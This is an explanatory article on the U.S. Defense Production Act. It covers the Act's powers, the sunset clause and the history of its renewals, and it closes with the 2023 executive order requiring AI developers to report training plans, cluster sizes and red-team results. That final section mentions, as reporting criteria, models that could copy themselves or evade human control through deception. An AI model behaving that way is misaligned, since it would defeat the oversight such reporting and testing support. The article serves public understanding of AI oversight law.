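# The Defense Production Act's renewal votes and its use to oversee artificial intelligence

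## What the Defense Production Act allows and when it expires

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a United States law that lets the president direct private industry toward national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for missiles and munitions, and also for pandemic ventilators and baby formula. The Act allows the government to put its own orders ahead of a company's other work, require a company to accept an order, lend or spend money on new production, and demand information about an industry. Most of these powers expire on a set date unless Congress passes a law to extend them. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, the powers are in force and due to expire on 11 December.

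In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering power to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act's stronger powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These powers come from different parts of the Act, so what the government could lawfully demand differed between the two cases.

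### The three surviving titles

The Act began with seven titles, and four of them, including the powers to requisition property and to fix wages and prices, had ended by mid-1953. Titles I, III and VII remain. In *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Levin (2025) roughly describes Title I as covering commands, Title III as covering money, and Title VII as covering everything else, including definitions and the expiry date.

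Almost all of the Act's powers to command companies are in one sentence, section 101(a). *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) lets the president give priority to any contract he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under this priorities power, a company must perform that contract ahead of its others. To secure the priority, the president may also require "acceptance and performance" of such contracts by "any person he finds to be capable of their performance". This compelled contracting applies even to companies that never wanted the government's business. The allocations power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities to the extent and "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defense needs.

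The sentence leaves much to the president's judgment ("deems", "finds"), but it also sets limits. It excludes contracts of employment, so the government cannot use it to keep a particular engineer in a job. It also lets the government compel a company to accept contracts only for the purpose of "assuring such priority". A company's lawyer can argue from those words that Congress wanted to stop suppliers from avoiding priority orders by refusing them, and did not mean to let the government demand something the company has never sold. A government lawyer can answer that the sentence requires only that the supplier be "capable". The text alone does not settle this, although the regulations, described below, tend to support the company's reading.

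Section 101(b) restricts one use of these powers. Before the government controls "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. President Trump made such a finding by executive order on 18 March 2020 for the medical resources needed against COVID-19, including protective equipment and ventilators. The U.S. Code prints the order under *Priority in contracts and orders*.

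The statute requires a scarcity finding only when the president uses Title I to control general distribution in the civilian market. An order to one company for one product does not do that, so the president can issue it without finding that anything is scarce. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the requirement too broadly, as a condition on any use of Title I.

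Section 702 broadly defines the materials, services and facilities these powers cover. "Materials" range from raw minerals to finished products and include the technical information that accompanies their use. "Services" include any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development, production or use of an industrial resource, as well as efforts for "other national defense programs and activities". "Facilities" are all types of buildings and structures, and services relating to their use, except for farms, places of worship and private homes. None of the definitions mentions software, AI models or computing time. A data center appears to be a facility, and renting out its processors appears to be a service. A trained model is harder to classify, though a lawyer could find some support in the text for calling it a "product", a "service" or "technical information".

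Title III is the money. The president can guarantee private loans, lend directly, commit to buying a product before anyone makes it, subsidize domestic materials, and install government equipment in private plants. Section 303 also covers moving emerging technologies from commercial research into defense use. These powers come with more paperwork than the commands do. Before using section 303, the president must personally determine in writing that:

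- the item is essential to the national defense;
- American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without government action;
- the chosen form of help is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

The president must then notify the banking committees of both chambers. If spending on a single shortfall would exceed $50 million, the government must also wait 30 days and obtain an act of Congress. These requirements do not apply if the president waives them during a declared national emergency or determines that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense capability.

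Use of Title III has varied widely. Levin found no sign that any president invoked it between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, while the Defense Department reported 56 active projects in 2024. Congress put about $952 million into the fund for these projects in fiscal years 2010 to 2019, and at least $4.4 billion in fiscal years 2020 to 2025. Some of the recent money has gone to microelectronics. Title III plays a small part in the disputes over AI because it gives the government no power to compel companies to do anything.

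### The power to demand information

Title VII contains the power that the government used on AI developers in 2023. Section 705 lets the president, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and records from any person, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's discretion, to the enforcement or administration of the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Nearly any large industry bears on that question, so it limits the power only loosely.

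The U.S. Code lists the section's safeguards under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The president must issue regulations ensuring that, before an inquiry begins, a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose, and that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data. A company can keep its original records on its premises if it provides a sworn copy. If the company requests confidential treatment, officials may not publish the information it provides unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. Willfully refusing to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An official who willfully leaks confidential material faces the same maximum penalties.

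Section 705 lets the government ask for information and carry out inspections, but not halt a product, change it or set conditions on its sale. The section could therefore support a rule requiring AI developers to report their safety tests, but requiring them to pass those tests would need another law.

The rest of Title VII includes voluntary agreements, which give cooperating companies a defense against antitrust claims, and a reserve of business executives whom the government can call up in an emergency. It also contains the law on reviewing foreign investment, which the interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States administers separately from the rest of the Act.

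### What counts as national defense, and who acts for the president

Nearly every power in the Act depends on the phrase "national defense", which covers much more than the armed forces. The current definition begins with "programs for military and energy production or construction". It also includes space, stockpiling, homeland security, help for other countries' militaries or critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". A second sentence adds emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

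The Act defines several of those terms. Homeland security means preventing terrorist attacks, reducing vulnerability to them and recovering from them. Critical infrastructure means systems, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which includes economic security and public health. A president could try to bring AI under the Act's definition of national defense through military programs, cyber-based infrastructure or energy. The definition has no general category for dangerous technology, so the government has to connect an AI system to one of the listed programs or to an activity "directly related" to one. A challenger could argue that the connection is not direct.

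Presidents delegate the power to issue these orders. The main delegation is still Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012. It divides the Title I powers among six cabinet secretaries. Agriculture handles food, Energy handles energy, Health and Human Services handles health resources, Transportation handles civil transport, and Defense handles water. Commerce handles all other materials, services and facilities, including chips, software and computing.

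The order also requires a written determination before anyone uses these powers. The secretary of defense makes it for military programs, the secretary of energy for energy programs, and the secretary of homeland security for the rest. The Pentagon therefore decides whether a military program deserves priority, then buys under rules that Commerce writes. A president can change this arrangement with another order, as President Trump did in March 2020 when he gave the health secretary Title I authority over everything needed to respond to COVID-19.

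### A rated order from the Pentagon to a supplier

Suppose the Pentagon needs radar units, and the company that makes them is busy with work for an airline. The secretary of defense has already determined in writing that the radar program promotes the national defense. The purchase now goes through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of regulations (15 CFR part 700) that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau notes in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) that the system covers contracts between two private companies as well as contracts with the government. The coverage of private contracts matters further down the supply chain.

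The Pentagon's buyer makes an order a rated order by marking it with one of two ratings, DO or DX. Under *Priorities and Allocations* in the government's purchasing rulebook, a DO order goes ahead of any unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of both. Orders with the same rating rank equally. The paperwork also carries a delivery date and a notice that this is "a rated order certified for national defense use". The Code of Federal Regulations prescribes the notice's wording alongside *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019).

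Under section 700.13, which the federal disaster agency FEMA reprints as *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a supplier such as the radar company must accept every rated order and fill it regardless of its other commitments. The same section lists the exceptions.

A supplier must reject a rated order if it cannot deliver by the requested date, but it cannot use unrated work already on its schedule as the reason. It must also reject a delivery date that would interfere with orders of equal or higher rating that it has already accepted. In both cases, it must offer the earliest date it can deliver.

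Other refusals are up to the supplier, provided it does not discriminate among customers. It may decline if:

- the buyer will not or cannot meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- the buyer, other than the government itself, makes the same item;
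- filling the order would break another Commerce rule or order under the Act.

Commerce can direct otherwise for emergency preparedness orders. These grounds come from the 2019 edition of the rule. Commerce amended part 700 in 2024, and *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the Code of Federal Regulations records further changes in July 2026.

The grounds about regular terms and about services not performed are the most relevant to a company that sells software or access to a model. The company can argue that a buyer has refused its regular terms if the buyer rejects published conditions that apply to every customer. If it would have to build something new to fill the order, it can argue that it does not supply the item. Neither ground helps a company that sets special conditions only for the government, because the regulation forbids giving rated orders different terms from comparable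 unrated orders.

If the radar company can meet both customers' delivery dates, nothing changes. If it can't, the airline must wait, even if that means diverting parts already in production for the airline. The company must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to build the radars. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the rating continues "from contractor to subcontractor to supplier", so a small firm that has never dealt with the Pentagon can receive a rated order.

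Section 707 of the Act blocks the airline from suing the radar company over the late delivery, because no one is liable for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. This protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid. The airline still bears the delay. The protection also gives the radar company a reason to comply with an order it suspects is unlawful, since it has no such protection if it refuses and the order turns out to be lawful.

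Besides the liability shield, section 707 contains a rule that favors the government: a supplier may not charge more for rated orders, or set different terms, than it would for generally comparable ones. The company still gets its ordinary price. Section 104 bars the government from using the Act to impose a lower one through price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution.

Section 103, which follows *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* in the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for a company to willfully refuse an order it had to accept. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, though the prison term may deter its executives. Section 706 is the more practical threat. Once the government shows that a company has broken the Act or is about to, a federal court is to grant an injunction or similar order, without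 requiring the government to post a bond.

Allocation orders are a separate instrument with a similar duty. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to "accept and comply with every allocation order received", subject to exceptions in the same section.

Civilian agencies also issue rated orders, and Levin gives two examples. After the hurricanes of 2017, FEMA issued 515 of them in about three months, for work such as building housing and restoring electrical systems. In April 2020, the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators.

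### What expires and what does not

Section 717, the sunset clause, ends Titles I, III and VII on a single date, except for four sections it lists by number. The main provisions divide as follows.

| Section of the Act | U.S. Code, title 50 | Subject | After the expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 4511 | Priorities, compelled contracting, allocations | Ends, except the energy power in 101(c) |
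| 103 | 4513 | Criminal penalties for Title I | Ends |
| 104 | 4514 | Limits on price controls and on weapons work | Permanent |
| 301–305 | 4531–4535 | Loans, purchases, subsidies | Ends |
| 702 | 4552 | Definitions | Ends |
| 705 | 4555 | Information gathering | Ends |
| 706 | 4556 | Injunctions and court jurisdiction | Ends |
| 707 | 4557 | Liability shield, ban on discriminating against rated orders | Permanent |
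| 708 | 4558 | Voluntary agreements | Permanent |
| 721 | 4565 | Review of foreign investment | Permanent |

None of the four permanent sections lets the government place a rated order. Section 104, besides its rule on prices, bars the government from using Title I to make a private party help with chemical or biological weapons unless the president or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it. Section 707 continues to protect companies that obeyed orders before the powers expired. The other two sections still let the government review foreign investment and use voluntary agreements, although the Act's definition of "national defense", which voluntary agreements rely on, technically expires with the rest of section 702.

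The energy exception comes from outside section 717. Section 101(c) lets the president require priority or allocation of materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies, after finding them scarce, critical and essential to that goal. Congress created this power in 1975 and provided in the same law that it would continue after the Act expires. Lists of the Act's permanent provisions tend to include the four sections but omit this one.

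After expiry, a savings clause still lets the government carry out contracts it has already made, and section 706 preserves suits and prosecutions over earlier violations.

The expiry date is hard to look up because the U.S. Code has lagged behind the extensions. The version of section 717 (*Termination of chapter*) that the government certified in April 2026 still gives 30 September 2025. By April 2026, Congress had already moved the date to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September 2026. It has since moved it to 11 December.

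The information-gathering power in section 705 seems to contradict the sunset clause, section 717. Section 705 entitles the president to information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which, read alone, would let the government keep demanding reports from AI developers for two years after the Act expired. But section 717 ends all of Title VII except the sections it exempts, and 705 is not one of them.

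The better reading is probably that the section 705 power ends with the rest. In 2003 Congress added section 707 to the list of exemptions but did not add section 705, which it amended in the same law. The editors of the U.S. Code also mark section 705 as subject to termination. However, courts try to avoid readings that make a statute's words meaningless, and this one leaves the two-year phrase with almost no effect. Even if a court gave the phrase effect, the government would still have to show that it needed the information to enforce or administer the Act. With the main powers gone, it could show this much more easily for old contracts and old violations than for a new reporting program.

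## Renewal votes from 1950 to 2024

Because the Act's powers expire, a president who wants to keep them needs Congress to pass a new law. A majority in either house can vote the bill down, the leaders of either house can decline to hold a vote, and 41 senators can usually block it by refusing to end debate. If the powers had no end date, Congress would have to pass a repeal to take them back, and the president could veto it. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

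Congress can attach conditions to a renewal because a president who vetoes the conditions also loses the powers. Congress loses most of this leverage when the renewal is a few lines in a larger bill that has to pass. In 2018, Congress put the renewal in section 1791 of the annual defense authorization act, according to the Congressional Research Service. On final passage, members who objected to the Defense Production Act's powers could vote against them only by voting against that entire bill.

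### The Korean War renewals and the end of four titles

The original Act ran for less than ten months, to 30 June 1951. That April, President Truman asked Congress for a two-year extension and stronger powers (Truman Library, 1951). The banking committees of both houses debated the subject for two months with what Time magazine called "leisureliness, skepticism and downright hostility". They had no bill ready by the deadline, so Congress passed a one-month stopgap extension.

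The law that followed on 31 July extended the Act for eleven months but reduced Truman's powers. It restricted price ceilings and stopped the government from building and running its own defense plants, according to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, an Army history of the Act. An amendment by Senator Homer Capehart let companies raise prices to recover extra costs they incurred under the Act, which undercut the effort to hold down inflation. Truman signed the law despite his anger about the restrictions.

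Much the same happened a year later. Many House members opposed any renewal, and Truman's failed attempt to seize the steel mills had added to the pressure to end controls. Truman signed a weaker law on 30 June 1952. The next day, he complained that he had asked Congress to strengthen the controls and it had "moved in the other direction" (Truman Library, 1952).

These two renewals are probably the best evidence in the Act's history that a sunset clause gives Congress leverage. Both times, a wartime president asked for more power and Congress gave him less, but he signed because the Act's powers would otherwise have expired.

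The four titles ended in 1953 under a president who didn't want them. Dwight Eisenhower had campaigned against direct controls, and voters liked the position. Bell adds that it was an easy one to take by then: defense production was meeting current needs, and ceasefire talks were under way in Korea. The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (U.S. Congress, 1953) gave the end dates. The titles on wages and prices and on labor disputes ended on 30 April, two months before Eisenhower signed the law. Credit control and requisition, which had let the government take property for defense and pay for it, ended on 30 June, the day he signed. (Bell puts the loss of all four in 1955, but the statute settles the date.)

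Congress extended Titles I, III and VII for two years because it found, in the law's opening declaration, that mobilization "continues to require some diversion of certain materials and facilities from civilian use" and more factory capacity than civilian demand would support. Title I authorizes the diversion, and Title III pays for the capacity.

Congress also narrowed the powers it kept. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, notes that the 1950 definition of national defense covered any agency "directly or indirectly concerned with national defense". The 1953 law limited the definition to military and atomic energy production or construction, military aid to foreign nations, stockpiling, and directly related activity. It also added the scarcity test in section 101(b).

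Congress seriously reviewed the act in 1953 and removed more power from it than in any renewal since. But Eisenhower and Congress wanted roughly the same thing, so the 1953 renewal is weaker evidence than those of 1951 and 1952 that Congress can take powers from a president who wants to keep them.

### How often Congress has renewed the Act

Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in a history of the Act for the Congressional Research Service, list all 53 laws up to 2018 that set or moved its expiry date. The first is the original Act, so 52 are renewals. Three more extensions since November 2025 bring the total to 55, or about one renewal every 17 months. This total is consistent with the official figure of "at least 53".

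The renewals varied widely in length. From 1956 to 1968, Congress renewed the Act for two years every second summer. Between June 1970 and October 1992 it passed 29 renewals, 14 of which extended the Act by less than six months. The shortest, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 4 October 1990, expired the next day. Congress passed only five renewals between 2003 and 2018, and four of them lasted five years or more.

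The longest renewal came in 2018 and moved the Act's expiry date by six years, to 30 September 2025. This gave presidents time to use the Act in new ways without soon facing a renewal vote. The Biden administration introduced its reporting requirement for AI developers in 2023, nearly two years before the Act was next due to expire.

Going by the dates in Neenan and Nicastro's list, presidents signed 24 of the 52 renewals after the old expiry date had passed. Most of the resulting gaps lasted between a day and four weeks, but seven lasted more than a month, in 1983, 1989, 1990–91, 1991, 1992, 1995 and 2003. The Congressional Research Service's count of "at least two" lapses in the past 40 years is therefore correct but low. Some of the gaps may have had little legal effect, since Congress backdated at least two of the late renewals, and the list covers only laws that changed the date in section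 717. Even so, agencies and companies had often seen the date pass and the powers return.

### The lapse of 1990 and 1991

By 1990, Congress was considering changes to the Act as well as a new expiration date. In *Comments Relating to Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act* (GAO, 1990), Congress's auditors supported a bill to modernize the Act, encourage investment in new production technology and bring national security and economic policy closer together. They also warned that a proposed stockpile fund could damage the existing stockpile program.

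In 1990, Congress extended the Act with three stopgap laws that changed only its expiry date. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, eight days before the Act's powers were due to expire. That day the House passed *Public Law 101-351* (U.S. Congress, 1990), which moved the date to 30 September. *Public Law 101-407* (U.S. Congress, 1990) then moved it to 5 October, and *Public Law 101-411* (U.S. Congress, 1990) to 20 October.

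Congress did not pass a fourth extension. House and Senate negotiators filed their agreed version of the larger bill on 23 October, three days after the powers lapsed, according to the Congressional Record's *Strategic Materials* index entry. That Congress adjourned at the end of the month without enacting the bill, and the next one had to start again. The timetable suggests that the negotiators ran out of time, and gives no sign that many members objected to the powers themselves.

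The votes of early 1991 support the same conclusion. The Senate passed renewal bills on 5 and 21 February. The House passed its own by 416 votes to none on 6 March, a week after the fighting in the Gulf ended (Voteview, *102nd Congress > House > Vote 28*). But the two houses did not agree on a single text until 2 August. Bush signed the *Defense Production Act Extension and Amendments of 1991* (U.S. Congress, 1991) on 17 August, almost ten months after the powers had expired. The act extended them only to 30 September, six weeks later.

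They lapsed again on that date. This time the disagreement was over provisions added to the renewal. In a *Statement of Administration Policy* (Bush, 1991), the White House asked the House for a simple extension to 1994. It objected to a provision that would have given the commerce secretary and the head of the Small Business Administration a say in which defense contractors received loans. In his statement on the Senate bill, Bush opposed new purchasing preferences, a report on alternative fuels and a policy of reciprocity in financial services.

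The banking committees have handled the Act since 1950, when it included titles on price and credit controls, and they kept it after those titles ended. This probably helps explain why a defense production bill ended up with financial provisions and a dispute over banks.

In late November 1991, Congress passed a stopgap, *Public Law 102-193* (U.S. Congress, 1991). Bush signed it on 6 December, and it lasted until 1 March 1992. The powers then lapsed again for almost eight months, until Bush signed a three-year renewal on 28 October 1992. In the two years from October 1990, the powers were actually in force for about 130 days.

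The United States therefore fought the Gulf War without the Act. In *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Ruane (2002), an Air Force lawyer, gives two reasons why it could. First, the government had a substitute in *Executive Order 12742*, which Bush signed on 8 January 1991, nine days before the fighting began. The order relied on older statutes, including a section of the 1948 draft law, to let the government place orders and require companies to fill them first. Agencies used priority ratings under the order to buy computers, communications equipment, satellite-based mapping systems and materials to protect troops from chemical weapons. Second, Cold War stockpiles were large enough that military and civilian buyers did not have to compete for much.

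Companies also cooperated. *The Industrial Base at War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) describes how the manufacturer AM General supplied shackles for shipping tanks within three days, without any government paperwork. Monthly production of military ration packs rose from three million to sixteen million as the number of producers grew from three to twenty-two.

It is unclear how reassuring this is, since the war was popular and lasted only 42 days. James Blackwell, who directed industrial base studies at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the magazine that a longer war without the Act would have led to "disastrous shortages" of spare parts and some ammunition. Ruane likewise warns against concluding that executive authority can easily replace Title I. A company that dislikes what the government wants to do with its product would be a harder test than AM General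 was, and no such case arose during the lapse.

Congress backdated the August 1991 law to 20 October 1990, so the Act was technically in force throughout the gap. It also backdated the stopgap that followed, to cover the second gap. Backdating can give legal cover to orders that officials issued and companies obeyed. It is much less useful against a company that refused an order at the time, because the company had no valid duty to obey it then and the Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws.

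### What the main renewals changed

Some renewals widened the Act, and others added limits or reporting requirements. The table lists the main changes, including one that Congress made in 1994 without renewing the Act.

| Year | Expiry date moved to | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 30 June 1955 | Ended four titles; shortened the definition of national defense; required a scarcity finding for civilian markets | Narrower |
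| 1991 | 30 September 1991 | Added services to the allocations power; made foreign investment review permanent | Wider |
| 1992 | 30 September 1995 | Created an industry database and a report on arms-sale side deals | More reporting |
| 1994 | No change | Added emergency preparedness to the definition | Wider |
| 2003 | 30 September 2008 | Added protection and restoration of critical infrastructure to the definition | Wider |
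| 2009 | 30 September 2014 | Added homeland security and critical infrastructure aid to foreign nations; dropped limits on Title III; created an interagency committee | Mostly wider |
| 2014 | 30 September 2019 | Restored limits on Title III; gave the committee a narrower job | Narrower |
| 2018 | 30 September 2025 | Moved the date; significantly changed foreign investment review | Section 101(a) unchanged |

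The three changes to the definition of "national defense", in 1994, 2003 and 2009, matter most for AI. Under the 1953 wording, a president would have had to connect an AI system to a military or atomic energy program, to stockpiling or to aid for a foreign military. Congress has since added civilian emergencies, infrastructure and homeland security. The 1994 change shows that Congress can widen the Act without waiting for it to expire, and a president has little reason to veto a bill that does so.

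Until 1991 the allocations power covered "materials and facilities". That year Congress inserted "services" between the two, under a heading that labeled the change a technical amendment. The addition may matter for computing, because a government lawyer would rely on it to argue that the power reaches cloud computing.

A renewal law can also create new powers. The law that renewed the Defense Production Act in August 1970 included the Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which President Nixon used to impose wage and price controls. It restored, in another form, the price-control power that had lapsed in 1953. Ruane calls the claim that Nixon imposed the controls under the Defense Production Act an urban legend.

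The 1992 renewal led to an argument about section 705, the information-gathering power that the government would later use on AI developers. Congress told the executive branch to build a database on the defense industry and let it collect the data under section 705. In *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992*, Bush (1992) objected that using subpoenas, searches and compulsory reports to do this "would intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into people's lives and businesses. He ordered agencies to ask for the information voluntarily unless the president specifically approved otherwise. The order covered only the database, and Bush said agencies could still use section 705 for other programs.

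The 2014 renewal is the clearest case since the 1950s of Congress taking back power it had granted. In 2009 Congress had removed several limits on Title III spending: the requirement for a personal determination by the president, the cost-effectiveness test and the $50 million cap. The 2014 law restored these limits, and they still apply. *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) describes the law just before that change. The 2014 law also required every agency with Title I powers to issue rules for using them and to review those rules each year.

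Compliance was slow. Neenan and Nicastro report that the Defense Department, which holds the Title I power over water, had produced only a preliminary draft of its rule by November 2018. Their 2023 report still lists the rule as outstanding.

The Defense Production Act Committee had a similar history. Congress created it in 2009 to bring together the departments that hold the Act's powers and advise the president on their use. Apparently no president ever appointed the executive director the 2009 law called for. In 2014 Congress confined the committee to planning and coordinating Title I and changed the rules for its chair and annual report. The committee's charter and the supporting agreement between the defense and homeland security departments then no longer matched the law. Neenan and Nicastro list no replacement for either.

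FEMA is formally responsible for coordinating the Act. Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*, calls the agency's role "largely incidental" and finds that the White House did the active coordination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress also no longer has a specialist body for the Act. The 1950 Act created a Joint Committee on Defense Production to oversee the programs, but Congress stopped funding it in 1977 and repealed the provision in the 1992 renewal.

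### Real review or routine

Critics can point to how little time Congress spends on these votes. The 416–0 vote of 1991 took place under suspension of the rules, a House procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments. The House used the same procedure in 2014. That year's debate fills three pages of the House record and one of the Senate's, according to the Congressional Record's *Defense Production Act* index entry, and the bill's text takes up part of the first page. The 1995 entry also lists three pages of House debate. In 2018 the renewal was one section of a defense bill.

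Ruane, who strongly supports the Act, says that Congress has renewed it with "usually only slight variations". Grabow (2026) is more critical in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that the Act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under presidents of both parties, partly because the definition of national defense has kept widening.

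The June 2001 hearing partly supports the view that scrutiny was light. Officials from the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments and from FEMA all testified in favor of renewal. The subcommittee's chairman, Peter King, described the lapse during the Gulf War as "brief", which Ruane corrects. Earlier that year, Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush had used the Act to keep natural gas flowing to California, and critics complained that Congress had meant it for military needs. The Act was due to expire that autumn, so Congress had an early chance to respond. In October, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September, it renewed the Act for two years and kept the emergency powers.

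A bill that gets only a short floor debate may still have been examined, because committees do most of the detailed work and the House tends to use suspension of the rules once they have settled their differences. The 2014 bill went through that way even though it restored a spending cap and other limits that presidents had been free of for five years. In 1990–92 Congress and the White House fought for so long over what to attach to the Act that they let its powers lapse three times. Members would not have done that if they had regarded renewal as a formality, although the fight was more about the additions than about the Act itself.

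Congress also started work early on the 2025 deadline. In March 2024, eighteen months before the Act was due to expire, Nicastro testified about its history and powers to a House subcommittee (Nicastro, 2024). After the Biden administration used Title III to support clean energy, members of that Congress introduced bills to stop presidents from using the Act for electric vehicles and solar panels, but none became law.

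Both sides have a case, because Congress has reviewed some parts of the Act much more closely than others. Most of the limits and reporting requirements it added after 1953 concern Title III spending, arms sales, foreign investment or antitrust. It has barely changed the power to command companies. The sentence in section 101(a) that grants this power is the same today as in the 1953 law, except for the word "services".

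Congress could as easily have kept the sentence's wording out of satisfaction as out of neglect. Ruane found very little controversy about the Act between 1953 and 2001. According to Cecire, the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year under the priorities power, as a normal part of buying equipment. Few suppliers were contesting the sentence, so Congress had little reason to rewrite it. Congress left the wording unchanged again in 2018, in the last renewal before the government used the Act on AI companies.

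## The 2023 order that made AI developers report to the government

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Most of the order told federal agencies what to do, but Section 4.2(a) also affected private companies. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government under the Defense Production Act.

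The stated purpose of section 4.2(a) was "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Act is ordinarily used to make sure the country can get what it needs for its defense, while verifying that a product is safe is usually a regulator's job. Much of the legal dispute over the section was about which of the two the government was doing.

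### What companies had to report

The order, which the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) prints in full, applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. They had to report "on an ongoing basis" about:

- any current or planned work to train such a model, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model);
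- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance for red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use, could find and exploit software flaws, could be used to influence real or virtual events, or could copy itself.

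Section 4.2(a) required companies to report red-team test results but did not expressly require them to run tests. The interim wording covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had run none could truthfully report none. Critics often described the section as a testing mandate, and the Utah Attorney General objected to its "mandatory testing and reporting requirements". The section also set no deadline tied to a model's release, although Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) describes a requirement to share test results before making models public.

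The order also required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This requirement could apply to a cloud provider that rented out its machines and never trained a model of its own.

### The thresholds

Under the order, a dual-use foundation model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses.

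A developer can't easily apply that definition to a model it has not yet trained. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions, and it supplied numbers for use in the meantime. Companies had to report on:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
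- any cluster of machines in a single data center, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second needs a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the same run would take about 29 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster at full use would reach it in under 17 minutes.

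A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a reportable cluster would have needed around 100,000 of them (the exact figure depends on the number format, which the order did not specify). A company could train a reportable model without a reportable cluster, since a cluster a tenth as fast would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full use. Conversely, the owner of a reportable cluster could use it to train many smaller models, all below the reporting threshold.

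Few if any models had crossed the main threshold of 10^26 operations when the order took effect, so at first it applied mainly to companies' plans. As late as September 2024, Commerce estimated that the threshold exceeded the computing used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

### The January 2024 survey and what companies submitted

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the first demands at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), describes the plan as a survey under the Act that would give officials information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies. Commerce sent the mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation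 models.

Three days later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". It also said companies now had to report large computing clusters.

Some companies answered the survey. In the proposed rule of September 2024, Commerce wrote that it had "collected information" through the survey, and it set out separate terms for companies that had already submitted complete answers. The public record doesn't include the companies' names or their answers. Commerce promised to keep the material confidential under section 705, the Act's information-gathering power. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to disclose details of future large models, but it appeared more than two months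 before the survey went out, so it does not show who answered.

In September 2024, Commerce estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, which is not much help either. The lower bound of zero is odd because Commerce had been collecting answers since January. It may have kept the range wide to protect confidential information, or most companies may have reported plans for models and clusters that did not yet exist.

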